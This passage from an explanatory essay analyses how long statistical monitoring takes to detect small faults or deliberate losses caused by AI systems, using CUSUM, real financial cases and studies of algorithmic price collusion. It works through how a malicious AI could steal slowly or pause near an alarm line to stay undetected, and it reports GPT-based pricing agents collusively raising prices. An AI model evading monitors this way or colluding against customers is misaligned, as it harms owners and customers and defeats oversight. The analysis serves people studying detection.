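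| 0.5 | 5 points | 400 |

The returns of two funds that own nearly the same shares might have a correlation of 0.995. The correlation is probably lower if the funds pick shares independently, and below 0.5, comparing them adds more noise than it removes.

### Pooling many accounts

An analyst can also average over accounts instead of years. If an AI manages 100 accounts whose random gains and losses are independent, the noise in their average is a tenth of the noise in one account. That again reduces the time needed from 400 years to 4.

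But accounts in the same market tend to gain and lose together. If the correlation between any two accounts is 0.2, the noise in the average is 5 × √(0.2 + 0.8/100), or about 2.3 points, and the wait is about 83 years. A million accounts would only reduce it to 80, because averaging doesn't remove the noise they share. The 100,000 clients of the $10 billion fund provide no more evidence than one client would, because they all own the same portfolio.

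Pooling works much better for purchases and prices. Take the AI that overcharges 20 million households by 10 cents on each weekly shop. If a household's bill typically varies by $40 from week to week, one household would need 640,000 shops, or more than 12,000 years, to reach a t-value of 2. The grocer collects that many bills in less than a day.

The grocer would still need to know what the bills should have been. It could show the AI's prices to one random group of customers and ordinary prices to another, then compare the bills. This would take about 1.3 million bills in each group. The grocer could therefore easily measure an overcharge that it profits from and its customers can't see.

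### Watching continuously

Analysts usually test repeatedly as data come in, rather than once after a fixed number of years. If they recalculate the t-value every month and raise an alarm the first time it passes 2, they will eventually flag a sound system.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for continuous monitoring, now called the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM. An earlier method by Shewhart looked only at the latest observation, so it was slow to detect small changes (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). Page's test instead adds small deviations together.

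Suppose a company measures each day how much more its purchasing AI paid than expected, in standard deviations, and wants to catch a lasting rise of 0.5. Each day it adds that day's figure to a running total and subtracts an allowance. If the total falls below zero, the company resets it to zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best allowance as half the rise the company wants to catch, here 0.25.

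If the first four days' figures are 0.6, −0.4, 1.1 and 0.3, the running total is 0.35, 0, 0.85 and then 0.9. While the AI works properly, the allowance lowers the total by 0.25 a day on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. After a fault raises daily costs by 0.5, the total rises by 0.25 a day on average until it crosses an alarm line.

A higher line means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 days between false alarms, the company can set the line at ln(10,000) / 0.5, or about 18.4, where ln is the natural logarithm. A total that climbs 0.25 a day takes about 74 days to get there. The general formula is

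delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / (shift² / 2)

For a shift of 0.1, the formula gives about 1,840 days, or more than seven years of trading days.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and the smaller the shift, the rarer they must be. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) gives delays calculated by solving the underlying equations numerically. These delays assume that the fault is present when monitoring starts, which is the worst case for this test. The table compares them with the formula's delays at one false alarm in 10,000 days.

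| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay from the formula | Delay from the full equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 days | 15 days |
| 0.5 | 74 days | 49 days |
| 0.1 | 1,840 days | 605 days |
| 0.01 | 184,000 days | 5,637 days |

The formula overstates the delay because it sets the alarm line higher than necessary. For a shift of 0.1, a line less than half as high still gives 10,000 days between false alarms. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) gives the correction terms that the formula omits.

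For small shifts, a standard approximation is much closer:

time between false alarms = (2 / s²) × (eᵇ − b − 1)

delay = (2 / s²) × (e⁻ᵇ + b − 1)

Here s is the shift and b measures the alarm line's height. Solving the first equation for b and substituting it into the second gives 49, 605 and 5,637 days for the last three rows of the table.

In the bottom row, the alarm sounds after 5,637 days on average if there is a fault and after 10,000 if there isn't, so an alarm is only weak evidence of a fault. The same is true for the fund, because its loss is a daily shift of only 0.006 standard deviations. The alarm sounds after about 27 years with the fault and 40 years without it. With the close reference system, the delay falls to about four and a half years, while false alarms stay 40 years apart.

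A more sophisticated test wouldn't do much better with the same data. Halme and Koivunen explain that no test with equally rare false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. This assumes that random variation is independent from day to day and that the analyst knows how results vary with and without the fault. Moustakides and colleagues compared CUSUM with a test that is best for faults starting long after monitoring begins. In that situation, the other test took 516 days to detect a shift of 0.1, and CUSUM took 531.

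Real monitoring rarely meets the calculation's assumptions. If bad days tend to follow bad days, a system with no fault will set off more false alarms than the calculation predicts. The analyst also has to guess the size of the fault in advance. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko cite experiments in which the rival test became much slower when researchers tuned it for the wrong change.

A gradual decline takes longer to catch than a sudden one. If the purchasing AI's costs rise by 0.001 standard deviations a day, the increase takes 250 days to reach the allowance of 0.25. Until then, the running total doesn't tend to climb.

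Investors already use the test on human fund managers. Morgan Stanley's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) describes a version, used by one of the bank's units, that adds comparisons with similar funds. The unit acknowledges that no independent party has tested its approach.

### A benchmark that contains the fault

All these calculations assume that the benchmark is sound. Suppose an analyst compares the fund with the average of many similar funds, which leaves 0.5 points of noise from the fund's own luck. If half of those funds use the same faulty AI, the average is 0.25 points too low, so the analyst sees only half of the loss. Detecting the loss then takes 16 years instead of 4. If 80% of the funds use the AI, it takes 100 years, and if all of them do, this comparison will never reveal the loss.

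A fault can also affect the benchmark indirectly. If a supermarket's AI raises prices and its rivals match them, the higher prices will look normal compared with the rivals' prices.

Operators also commonly compare an AI with its own past results, but this reveals only changes. It misses a fault present since launch because the past results already include the fault's effects. To find such a fault, the operator would need results from before the AI was introduced or from a different system.

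These problems conflict with the need for a close comparison. A useful reference system has to have the same random gains and losses as the fund, but not the same faults. The easiest way to get a correlation of 0.995 is to build the reference from the same model and data, which may give it the same fault.

### Many tests at once

In a 2010 paper on mutual funds, Fama and French pointed out that with so many funds, many have extreme returns by chance. A regulator that monitors 1,000 AI systems has the same problem. If each system's test gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, the regulator will get one about every 10 days.

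To get back to one false alarm in 10,000 days overall, the regulator has to make each test a thousand times less likely to give one. This would only roughly double the time needed to find a shift of 0.5, from 49 days to about 104, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms.

The adjustment adds more time to slow comparisons. Suppose the regulator tests each of the 1,000 systems once against a close reference and wants no more than a 5% chance of making any false accusation. It must then require a t-value of about 4.1 instead of 2. To have an 80% chance of finding the half-point loss, it needs 24 years of data instead of 8.

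Sometimes a single fault affects several data streams at once, and pooling those streams would help if the analyst knew which they were. Halme and Koivunen describe how much this uncertainty can delay detection. Their formula for the shortest possible delay has one term that depends on the false-alarm rate and another that grows with the number of streams. With 100 streams and one false alarm in 10,000 observations, the second term is about 12 times the first, though the formula leaves out a constant.

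The same study also simulated 100 streams to compare ways of pooling them. Methods that ignore weak signals did best when the change affected only one stream, while a method that combines many weak signals became more competitive as the change spread. An analyst who doesn't know whether a faulty AI harms one group of customers badly or everyone slightly would have to run both kinds of test.

### Losses that come in large pieces

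The basic rule also assumes that the record contains typical examples of the losses. The AI that sells disaster insurance too cheaply, with its 1 in 20 chance each year of a $400 million payout, breaks this assumption. After ten years without a disaster, the analyst would measure a profit of exactly $10 million every year, with no noise. The t-value for a profit would be infinite, even though the system loses $10 million a year on average.

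The true noise is about $87 million a year. If the analyst knew this, they would need about 300 years, by the basic rule, to show that the insurance loses money.

The insurance business breaks even if the chance of a payout in a given year is 1 in 40. An analyst would need about 118 years without a payout to be 95% confident that the chance is lower than that. As with funds that have spotless records, it is quicker to examine what the AI has promised to pay than to wait for a long record.

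### Recent work on AI models that get worse

Testers can give two versions of an AI model exactly the same tasks and compare their answers one by one, which investors can't do with fund managers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to check whether a model has lost accuracy after engineers compress it to make it cheaper to run.

The test counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions are equally good, each should be right on about half of these. The same method could work for a purchasing AI. Suppose it and a reference system handle the same 10,000 orders and pay the same price on 9,000 of them. If the reference system pays less on 550 of the other 1,000, chance alone would produce a result at least that far in its favor less than once in a thousand tries.

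Kübler and colleagues calculate that matching the answers in this way typically reduces the variance of the comparison about fivefold. They tested a small Llama model on 25,282 questions, and one form of compression reduced its accuracy by about 0.8 points. The probability of a drop that large occurring by chance was about 1 in 60,000. When they ran the original model again, tiny rounding differences changed 1.3% of its answers between right and wrong, but the test correctly did not flag this as a loss of accuracy.

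The smallest loss the paper highlights is 0.3 points, on a larger Llama model. This result is less certain because chance would produce it about 1 time in 40. By the paper's formula, a comparison of that size would detect a real 0.3-point drop only about two times in three.

The experiments cover sudden changes between two versions, but the formula also shows how a gradual decline could go undetected. Suppose a model loses 0.05 points of accuracy a month, and a tester compares each month's version with the previous one on about 20,000 questions. If the answers change about as often as they did for the larger Llama model, each comparison has only about a 10% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% for a model that has lost no accuracy. After a year the model has lost 0.6 points, and a comparison with the original version would catch the decline about 99% of the time.

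These tests need questions with known answers, so they don't work for decisions with slow results, such as this morning's mortgage approvals.

### How much a patient thief could take

The argument that a malicious AI could go undetected depends on it being able to choose how much to take. CUSUM makes that choice harder because the expected detection delay depends on the amount. The table applies the approximation to the $10 billion fund, assuming a close reference system, one false alarm every 40 years, and an owner who has tuned the test to the amount being taken.

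| Amount taken each year | Average time to an alarm | Total taken by then |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20 years | $200 million |
| $25 million | 9.7 years | $240 million |
| $50 million | 4.5 years | $220 million |
| $100 million | 1.7 years | $170 million |
| $200 million | 7 months | $120 million |

An AI that steals less each year can take more in total before it is detected, but only down to about $25 million a year. Below that, the extra time no longer makes up for the smaller amounts. Without the reference system, an AI that took $50 million a year would have about 27 years before it was detected and could take almost $1.4 billion.

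The owner could still lose more than the table suggests. If the AI stole $10 million a year, alarms would be only twice as frequent as false ones, so the owner might dismiss them. An AI that could see the running total could also stop stealing whenever the total approached the alarm line and resume after the total fell.

### Which damage the data can reveal

People can detect a small, steady loss quickly when an AI makes many similar decisions and they have a sound comparison for the results. Decisions about prices, routine purchases and card fraud often meet these conditions. The view that existing checks find bad systems is strongest in these cases, provided that the person with the data wants to know about the loss.

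No one could detect a loss of half a percentage point a year within a human lifetime using data from a single fund with no close comparison. The fund's clients could read their statements carefully for 40 years without finding a good reason to leave.

When losses appear late, the time needed to detect them depends more on the feedback delay than on the noise. Suppose a sound lender would see 2% of its mortgages default within five years, and a faulty AI raises this to 2.2%. About 20,000 loans are enough to reach a t-value of 2 if their defaults are independent. A large bank may approve that many in a few months, but it will have to wait five years to see how many default. A recession during those years would affect all the loans together and make the difference harder to see.

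Results alone can't reveal a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet, or a fault that every available benchmark shares. They also can't reveal a missed gain unless somebody tracks the rejected options. An investor whose AI turns down 1,000 start-ups could record what happens to them, but still couldn't learn what the ones that closed for lack of money might have earned.

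## How long real failures stayed hidden

Clients who looked only at a fund's returns could need centuries to prove that a fault had cost them half a percentage point a year. But people have found faults in real automated systems within about two to six years, mostly by examining how the systems worked rather than waiting for results. Knight Capital and Zillow found their problems much sooner, but they were losing large amounts of their own money.

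### AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion

AXA Rosenberg was a Californian investment firm whose computer model chose shares for pension funds and other large clients, with little human involvement. One part of the model measured a portfolio's risks, such as its dependence on banks or oil companies. Another part, the optimizer, weighed those risks against expected returns and recommended which shares to hold.

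In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk model. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), some components reported risks as decimals and others as percentages, and the code that linked them to the optimizer failed to convert the decimals. A risk of 5% could therefore arrive as 0.05, a hundredth of its proper size. As a result, the optimizer largely ignored risks that many companies share, such as a slump in one industry. (Court papers cited by Stempel (2011) date the mistake to January 2007.)

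The firm's simulations before the launch didn't reveal the error, and nobody independent checked the two programmers' work. Once the model was running, everyone could attribute poor returns to the financial crisis instead. Clients complained about performance and about owning too much of certain industries. Even after employees had found the error, the firm told a client that market volatility was responsible.

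The loss was small compared with the money involved. The error cut returns in 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios (43%) by a total of $217 million. The firm managed about $70 billion at the end of 2009. If the affected portfolios held 43% of that money, they lost roughly 0.3 percentage points a year over two and a half years. By the basic rule, with 5 points of noise, detecting a loss that small would take more than 1,000 years. The clients noticed a problem much sooner because they could see which industries they owned.

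An employee found the error in June 2009, about 26 months after the launch. He was testing another version of the risk model and noticed unexpected results when he compared it with the existing one. The new version had, by accident, provided a reference for checking the existing model. A separate team in London was already testing the existing model because clients had complained, and was close to finding the error by August, so the complaints would probably have exposed it a few months later anyway.

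The discovery didn't benefit clients for some time. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told employees to keep quiet about the error and leave it in place until the new version was ready. When a director asked about the model's poor performance in October, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. By then the firm had corrected the US portfolios without telling some members of the committee that approved the change. An employee told the chief executive about the error in November. The firm told the SEC on March 31, 2010, the day its examiners arrived, and told clients two weeks later.

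The firm's accounts didn't show the loss, so a consultancy, Cornerstone Research, estimated it. For each month, it estimated how much extra exposure the error had created and how that exposure had affected returns. For example, if the error put an extra $5 million of a portfolio into bank shares, and banks returned 10 percentage points less that month than the shares the portfolio would otherwise have held, the error cost the portfolio $500,000. Cornerstone then assumed that clients would have reinvested the missing money.

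AXA Rosenberg repaid the full $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted an industry ban. Neither admitted the SEC's findings. Stempel reported that the firm and Rosenberg also agreed to pay $65 million to settle an investor lawsuit. Clients left over the error only after the firm disclosed it, and their departure was part of the reason the firm managed only $29 billion by June 2011.

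### The altered models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a hedge fund that combines forecasts from many models. A new model helps the fund only if it predicts something the others don't. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, who built models there, secretly altered at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other models.

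Suppose a fund puts $10 million into a stock for each model that predicts a rise. Investing $30 million may be reasonable if three models predict a rise independently, but if two of them duplicate the third, the fund has bet $30 million on one forecast. Wu's changes allegedly caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it hadn't intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million.

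A model that copies a good forecast will itself look accurate, so testing each model separately wouldn't expose the copying. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu changed the models after the firm had approved them, and that he had tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform. The firm's overall results wouldn't have revealed the harm either. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that other funds, including some for Two Sigma's executives and employees, had gained about $450 million from the changes.

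The alleged scheme lasted up to 21 months. City News Service, a Shanghai news outlet, reports that managers noticed unusually high correlations among several models in the summer of 2023 and began investigating. Wu had also boasted about his income on the social media platform RedNote, and the post reportedly drew attention to his work. Prosecutors allege that when the firm discovered the scheme, he altered the models again to hide what he had done.

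In a January 2025 settlement, the SEC found that Two Sigma employees had recognized by March 2019 that model builders could change important settings without approval. This was long before anyone allegedly exploited the weakness, but the firm didn't fix it until August 2023. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties and had already repaid the clients' $165 million. The SEC also objected to agreements requiring departing employees to state that they hadn't complained to any government agency. Such a requirement could discourage the people most likely to know about a hidden fault from reporting it.

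Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024, and in September 2025 he faced an SEC civil case and criminal charges. He was a fugitive at the time, and no court had tested the allegations. He had received about $23 million in pay that prosecutors say his changes inflated. Clients who lost money got it back. According to Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire’s Two Bitter Wars*, Two Sigma says its assets are at a record high, although a feud between its founders has driven some large clients away.

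### Five years of wrong labels at Citadel Securities

Citadel Securities, one of the largest US brokers, had to label every order to sell shares as "long" if it owned the shares or "short" if it didn't. Regulators use the labels to police short selling. The SEC (2023) estimated that the firm mislabeled several million orders from September 2015 to September 2020.

The cause was a delay in updating the firm's record of what it owned. Suppose Citadel Securities owned no shares in a company and a client wanted 5,000. The firm bought 5,000 in the market and immediately sold them to the client, so it again owned none. But if the client had asked for a single report at the end of a large order, the software also waited until then to record the sale. In the meantime, it still counted the 5,000 shares as the firm's. If the firm sold 2,000 shares on its own account during that time, the software labeled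 the sale "long" instead of "short".

Citadel Securities had far more monitoring than AXA Rosenberg. It reviewed its labeling system every year, and two automated tools compared its labels each day with an independently calculated position. Neither the reviews nor the tools caught the mistake. The SEC doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that each error lasted only minutes or hours and corrected itself when the client's report went out. The wrong labels were also a tiny fraction of the firm's orders and went in both directions.

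Employees found the mistake during an internal compliance review and corrected the software three business days later. The public learned of it three years after that, through a settlement in which the firm paid a $7 million penalty. The SEC didn't identify any client losses. *Coding error triggers US$7 million fine for Citadel* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the matter hadn't affected the quality of clients' trades.

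The main damage was to the information regulators received. For five years, the firm answered their requests for trading data with records that included wrong labels. Those records could have misled a regulator using them to look for misconduct elsewhere.

### A health algorithm with the wrong target

The three financial systems did something their owners hadn't intended, but an algorithm can also cause harm while doing exactly what its owner asked. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from specialist nurses. The software was meant to find the sickest patients, but it ranked them by how much their care was likely to cost.

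The software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were because it used the cost of care as a substitute for illness. This seemed sensible because sick people usually cost more, but Black patients often had less access to care, and they cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick White patients. Among patients near the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected, but would have made up 46.5% if it had treated equally sick people alike.

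A hospital that tested how well the software predicted costs, its stated target, would have found no fault, because the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Doctors could consider some patients the software hadn't selected automatically, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Patients didn't know they had reason to complain, because nobody had told them that they would have been offered a nurse under a different ranking. The case fits Christiano's warning about measurable stand-ins for what people want, except that the failure didn't depend on the software learning to manipulate anyone.

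The researchers found the bias because a hospital gave them both the software's scores and the patients' medical records, which let them compare the scores with a direct measure of health. The records covered 2013 to 2015, and the study appeared in October 2019, nearly four years after the records ended. The study doesn't establish when the bias began.

The manufacturer and the researchers then tested a new target that combined predicted health and cost. It reduced the bias by 84% in data on 3.7 million insured patients. The test doesn't show how quickly hospitals replaced the old version, and the study doesn't mention compensation for patients. New York regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company that month to demand changes. A federal rule issued in 2024 gave hospitals and insurers until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

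### What revealed the faults

| Case | Time hidden | From discovery to disclosure | What revealed it | Estimated loss | Repaid to those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | 26 months | Almost 10 months | An employee compared two versions of the risk model | $217 million | $217 million, plus a $65 million settlement |
| Two Sigma (alleged) | Up to 21 months | About 2 months, through the press | Managers saw that models were too similar | At least $165 million | $165 million |
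| Citadel Securities | 5 years | 3 years | An internal compliance review | No client loss identified | Nothing |
| Health algorithm | Start unknown, in use by 2013 | Published in 2019 | Outside researchers compared its scores with medical records | Not measured in money | No compensation reported |

Employees or managers found all three financial faults. The SEC didn't find any of them first, although its approaching examination seems to have pushed AXA Rosenberg to disclose its error. This fits Hayek's view that useful knowledge is local, since the people who noticed the faults were already working with the models. But local knowledge alone didn't protect AXA Rosenberg's clients, who kept losing money for months while a handful of people at the firm knew about the error.

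Chance also helped expose these failures. AXA Rosenberg's employee found the error because the firm happened to be building a replacement model, and Wu might have attracted less attention if he hadn't boasted.

Routine monitoring has a mixed record. It seems to have caught the copied forecasts at Two Sigma, but Citadel Securities' daily checks missed a mistake in the labels they were meant to verify. The compliance review that succeeded may have looked for something different. Outside researchers found a problem that the hospital's own checks couldn't, but only because the hospital gave them confidential data.

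### How much fraud nobody finds

Individual cases can't show how often problems go undetected. Economists have tried to estimate this for corporate fraud and price-fixing, where the culprits hide what they are doing.

The best-known estimate of how much corporate fraud goes undetected relies on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm that failed in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined them closely. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this scrutiny to reveal frauds that had begun earlier. Suppose 9 in every 100 former Andersen clients were caught committing fraud, compared with 3 in every 100 similar companies with other auditors. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny caught only a third of it.

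Dyck and colleagues found that roughly a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. They also estimated that 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients missed some frauds, the share that normally goes unnoticed is larger than two-thirds. The estimate would be too pessimistic if those clients had been more dishonest than other companies to begin with. In a 2014 draft with the same title, Dyck and colleagues put the detected share at a quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven.

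The standard estimate of how often price-fixing gets caught comes from *Price Fixing* (1991), in which Bryant and Eckard studied 184 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 1988. They concluded that a cartel had at most a 13% to 17% chance of getting caught in a given year. They inferred this from how long the known cartels lasted, assuming that cartels form and get caught at steady average rates. If the authorities catch 15% of cartels each year, a cartel lasts 6.7 years on average before getting caught, and about 44% are still running after five years.

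The figure is an upper limit because the sample contains only cartels that the authorities eventually caught, and including better-hidden ones would lower the estimate. The sample also predates the 1993 revision of the US leniency program, which lets the first company to confess avoid prosecution. Leniency may make ordinary cartels easier to catch today, but it can't help much if pricing algorithms learn on their own to keep prices high, because no employee would have an agreement to confess.

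These rates can be used to roughly check the argument that a malicious AI does best by stealing slowly. The AI in the earlier example, which diverts $4 million a year in overpayments, would take more on average than it would in a single $50 million theft only if the chance of discovery is below 8% a year. At 15% a year, it would take only about $27 million on average. A thief with the same odds of discovery as the cartels in Bryant and Eckard's sample would therefore do better to take the money at once. But the true odds of discovery may be lower, and an AI that makes small overpayments doesn't need accomplices who could confess.

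Fraud by employees seems to come to light sooner. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys investigators about cases they have worked on. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, the same as in *Occupational Fraud 2024*.

The frauds' durations varied widely around the average. A third lasted less than six months and only 5% lasted more than five years, according to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years.

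The ACFE has no way to measure undetected fraud. Its often-quoted figure that organizations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud is an estimate by investigators, who know a lot about fraud but only from the cases that reached them.

### What the known cases leave out

Any collection of known failures makes discovery look faster and more certain than it is. Suppose 100 faults begin in the same year. Fifty of them each have a 50% chance of being discovered each year, and the other 50 each have a 2% chance. After ten years, people will have found about 59 faults, two-thirds of them in the first two years. Someone who studied only those 59 would conclude that faults usually surface quickly, even though the other 41 were still doing damage.

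The public record also omits many faults that companies found quickly. A bank that corrects a pricing error a day after noticing it has little reason to publish it. AXA Rosenberg's mistake became famous largely because the firm concealed it and had promised controls that it didn't apply. Few outsiders would have heard of it if the firm had corrected the code in the first week. Known cases therefore exaggerate how long a typical fault lasts, but they also omit the faults that last longest, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

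Fraud statistics are also an imperfect guide to honest errors. People who commit fraud try to hide it, which makes it harder to discover, but angry colleagues and rivals may report them. Nobody hides an honest mistake at first, but nobody has a grudge that would lead them to report it either. The missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg went unnoticed for 26 months before anyone tried to conceal it.

Most of the known cases also involve people or fairly simple software. AXA Rosenberg's employee could trace the problem to a specific conversion missing from the code. A neural network learns its behavior from data, so a fault may not correspond to any line of code a programmer can correct. AI agents can leave more evidence, though, since they often record their reasoning and every action they take. The companies whose agents broke into outside systems in 2026 learned of it within days or months,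 but those break-ins had victims who could complain.

A company that replaces its staff with AI agents also loses people who might notice a failure. Employees found the errors at AXA Rosenberg and Citadel Securities. Professional Security (2026) reports that 43% of the frauds in the latest ACFE survey were discovered through a tip, and more than half of those tips came from employees, so employees revealed over a fifth of all the frauds.

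## Whether competition removes AI whose harm falls on others

Competition can shrink a faulty AI's influence even if no employee finds the fault. If the AI makes a company less profitable, the company may grow more slowly than its rivals until few people depend on it. But if the loss falls on customers or the public, the fault may raise the company's profits and help the AI spread.

### How slowly a weak company shrinks

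The time a company takes to shrink to half its rival's size, if they start out equal, is about

years = 0.69 / difference in growth rates

If a company grows 1 percentage point a year slower than its rival, its size relative to the rival halves in about 69 years. If it grows 5 points a year slower, that takes about 14 years.

The supermarket chain whose purchasing AI pays 1% too much for stock loses almost a quarter of its profit. Suppose it would normally earn 10% a year on its capital and reinvest half of that, so that it grows 5% a year. With a quarter of the profit gone, it grows 3.75% a year and takes about 55 years to shrink to half the size of a sound rival. Its managers will probably investigate the missing profit long before then. Competition therefore removes faults mainly by alarming managers, and only slowly by replacing companies. (A company that was barely profitable to begin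 with could go bankrupt much sooner.)

The same arithmetic favors the grocer whose pricing AI takes an extra $104 million a year from 20 million households. If the extra profit lets the grocer grow 1 point a year faster, its honest rival shrinks to half its size in 69 years. The rival's managers also have to explain why their profits are lower.

### A market that can't tell its machines apart

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models how a fault can spread when buyers can't see it clearly. In the model, machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each firm uses one machine, which lasts for one round of production. People decide how much electricity the machine gets, but its software determines what it makes. Software with setting h puts the first h units of output into new machines and the rest into consumer goods. Every new machine gets a copy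 of the same software.

The best setting is 1, because each machine then replaces itself and consumers get everything else. Suppose a copying error changes the setting to 1.01. The faulty machine makes 1% more machines and slightly fewer goods. If a new machine sells for as much as the goods it displaces, the owner loses nothing. But if nobody intervenes, the ratio of faulty to sound machines doubles in about 70 rounds.

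If buyers could read the software perfectly, they could refuse to pay for machines with a setting above 1. Firms would then have no reason to give those machines enough electricity to multiply, and the fault would die out. But any setting above 1 would spread if buyers couldn't tell the machines apart at all.

Ely and Szentes are mainly interested in the case between these two, where buyers see a noisy reading of how many machines the seller produced. A sound machine produces one, so its reading falls between 1 − a and 1 + a, where a is the largest possible error. Buyers treat every reading in that range as normal. If the market scraps everything made by a machine with a higher reading, the number of faulty machines is multiplied each round by

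h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the chance that the error is no larger than x.

Suppose the error can be as large as 0.1 and follows a triangular distribution, so large errors are less likely than small ones. A machine with a setting of 1.01 then has a 1 in 200 chance of giving an impossible reading. The number of such machines grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so they spread. A machine with a setting of 1.02 has a 1 in 50 chance, and the number of these machines changes by a factor of 1.02 × 0.98, which is just below 1, so the market removes them.

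Ely and Szentes prove that this happens whenever the readings are less than perfectly accurate. As a fault gets smaller, the chance of catching it falls much faster than the advantage it gives. In the only stable outcome, machines produce only more machines, leaving nothing for people to consume.

The proof shows where the economy ends up but not how long it takes to get there. In the example, the machines with a setting of 1.01 take about 140 rounds to double relative to the sound ones. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, even the fastest-spreading fault would take about 14,000 rounds to do so. Buyers in the model judge each machine by a single reading. If they could average the readings from machines with the same software, about 67 machines would give a t-value of 2 for the 1.01 fault.

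The model applies better to an AI that helps build or choose its successors than to one that buys groceries. But it illustrates a general weakness of markets. A fault can't lower a product's price if buyers can't distinguish the fault from noise.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Pricing software provides the best evidence on harm that falls on others, because a higher price can benefit the seller at the customer's expense. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which sellers set prices by Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward in each situation. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

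In the two-seller market, each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, was about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would have charged about 1.92. The algorithms typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. In one setting, the share was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

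When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The threat of this retaliation can keep prices high. Suppose two shops each earn $13,000 a day at high prices and $10,000 at low ones. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $15,000 a day until the rival responds. If the rival takes a month to match the price cut, the first shop gains $60,000 before its profits fall. If the rival's software responds the next day, the shop gains only $2,000, then earns $3,000 a day less than it did before the cut for as long as prices stay low.

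The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which made it doubtful that real sellers would use them. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no record of which stations adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set prices. They also used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt. This reduced the risk of attributing to the software margin increases that would have happened anyway.

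Margins rose only at stations with local competitors and, in areas with two stations, only if both had adopted the software. In a 2020 working version of the study, the increase was 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station areas where both had adopted. Margins in those areas began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted, so an early check would have found no increase.

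If the software had only helped stations predict demand, it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. The pattern therefore suggests that it weakened competition. But the researchers inferred adoption from prices and couldn't inspect the software, so they can't show exactly how it did so.

If a station normally earns 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase in that margin adds about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Few drivers would notice that among the normal changes in the price of oil.

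### Language-model agents

Large language models can set prices without long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on GPT-4 in the two-seller market for 300 rounds and instructed each to maximize long-run profit. Each agent could see both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. The agents couldn't email each other, unlike those that fixed prices in the simulated vending business.

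The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the agent should protect its profits, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. With the version about lower prices, prices averaged 1.69, about 15% above the competitive price. The version about protecting profits led to even higher prices, and the sellers' combined profits came close to a monopolist's.

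The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes.

A seller might cause these high prices without meaning to. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, it answered no. An owner who read this answer and the agent's instructions would find no sign of a plan to overcharge customers.

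The problem persisted with a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the instructions about protecting profits, and prices averaged 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price.

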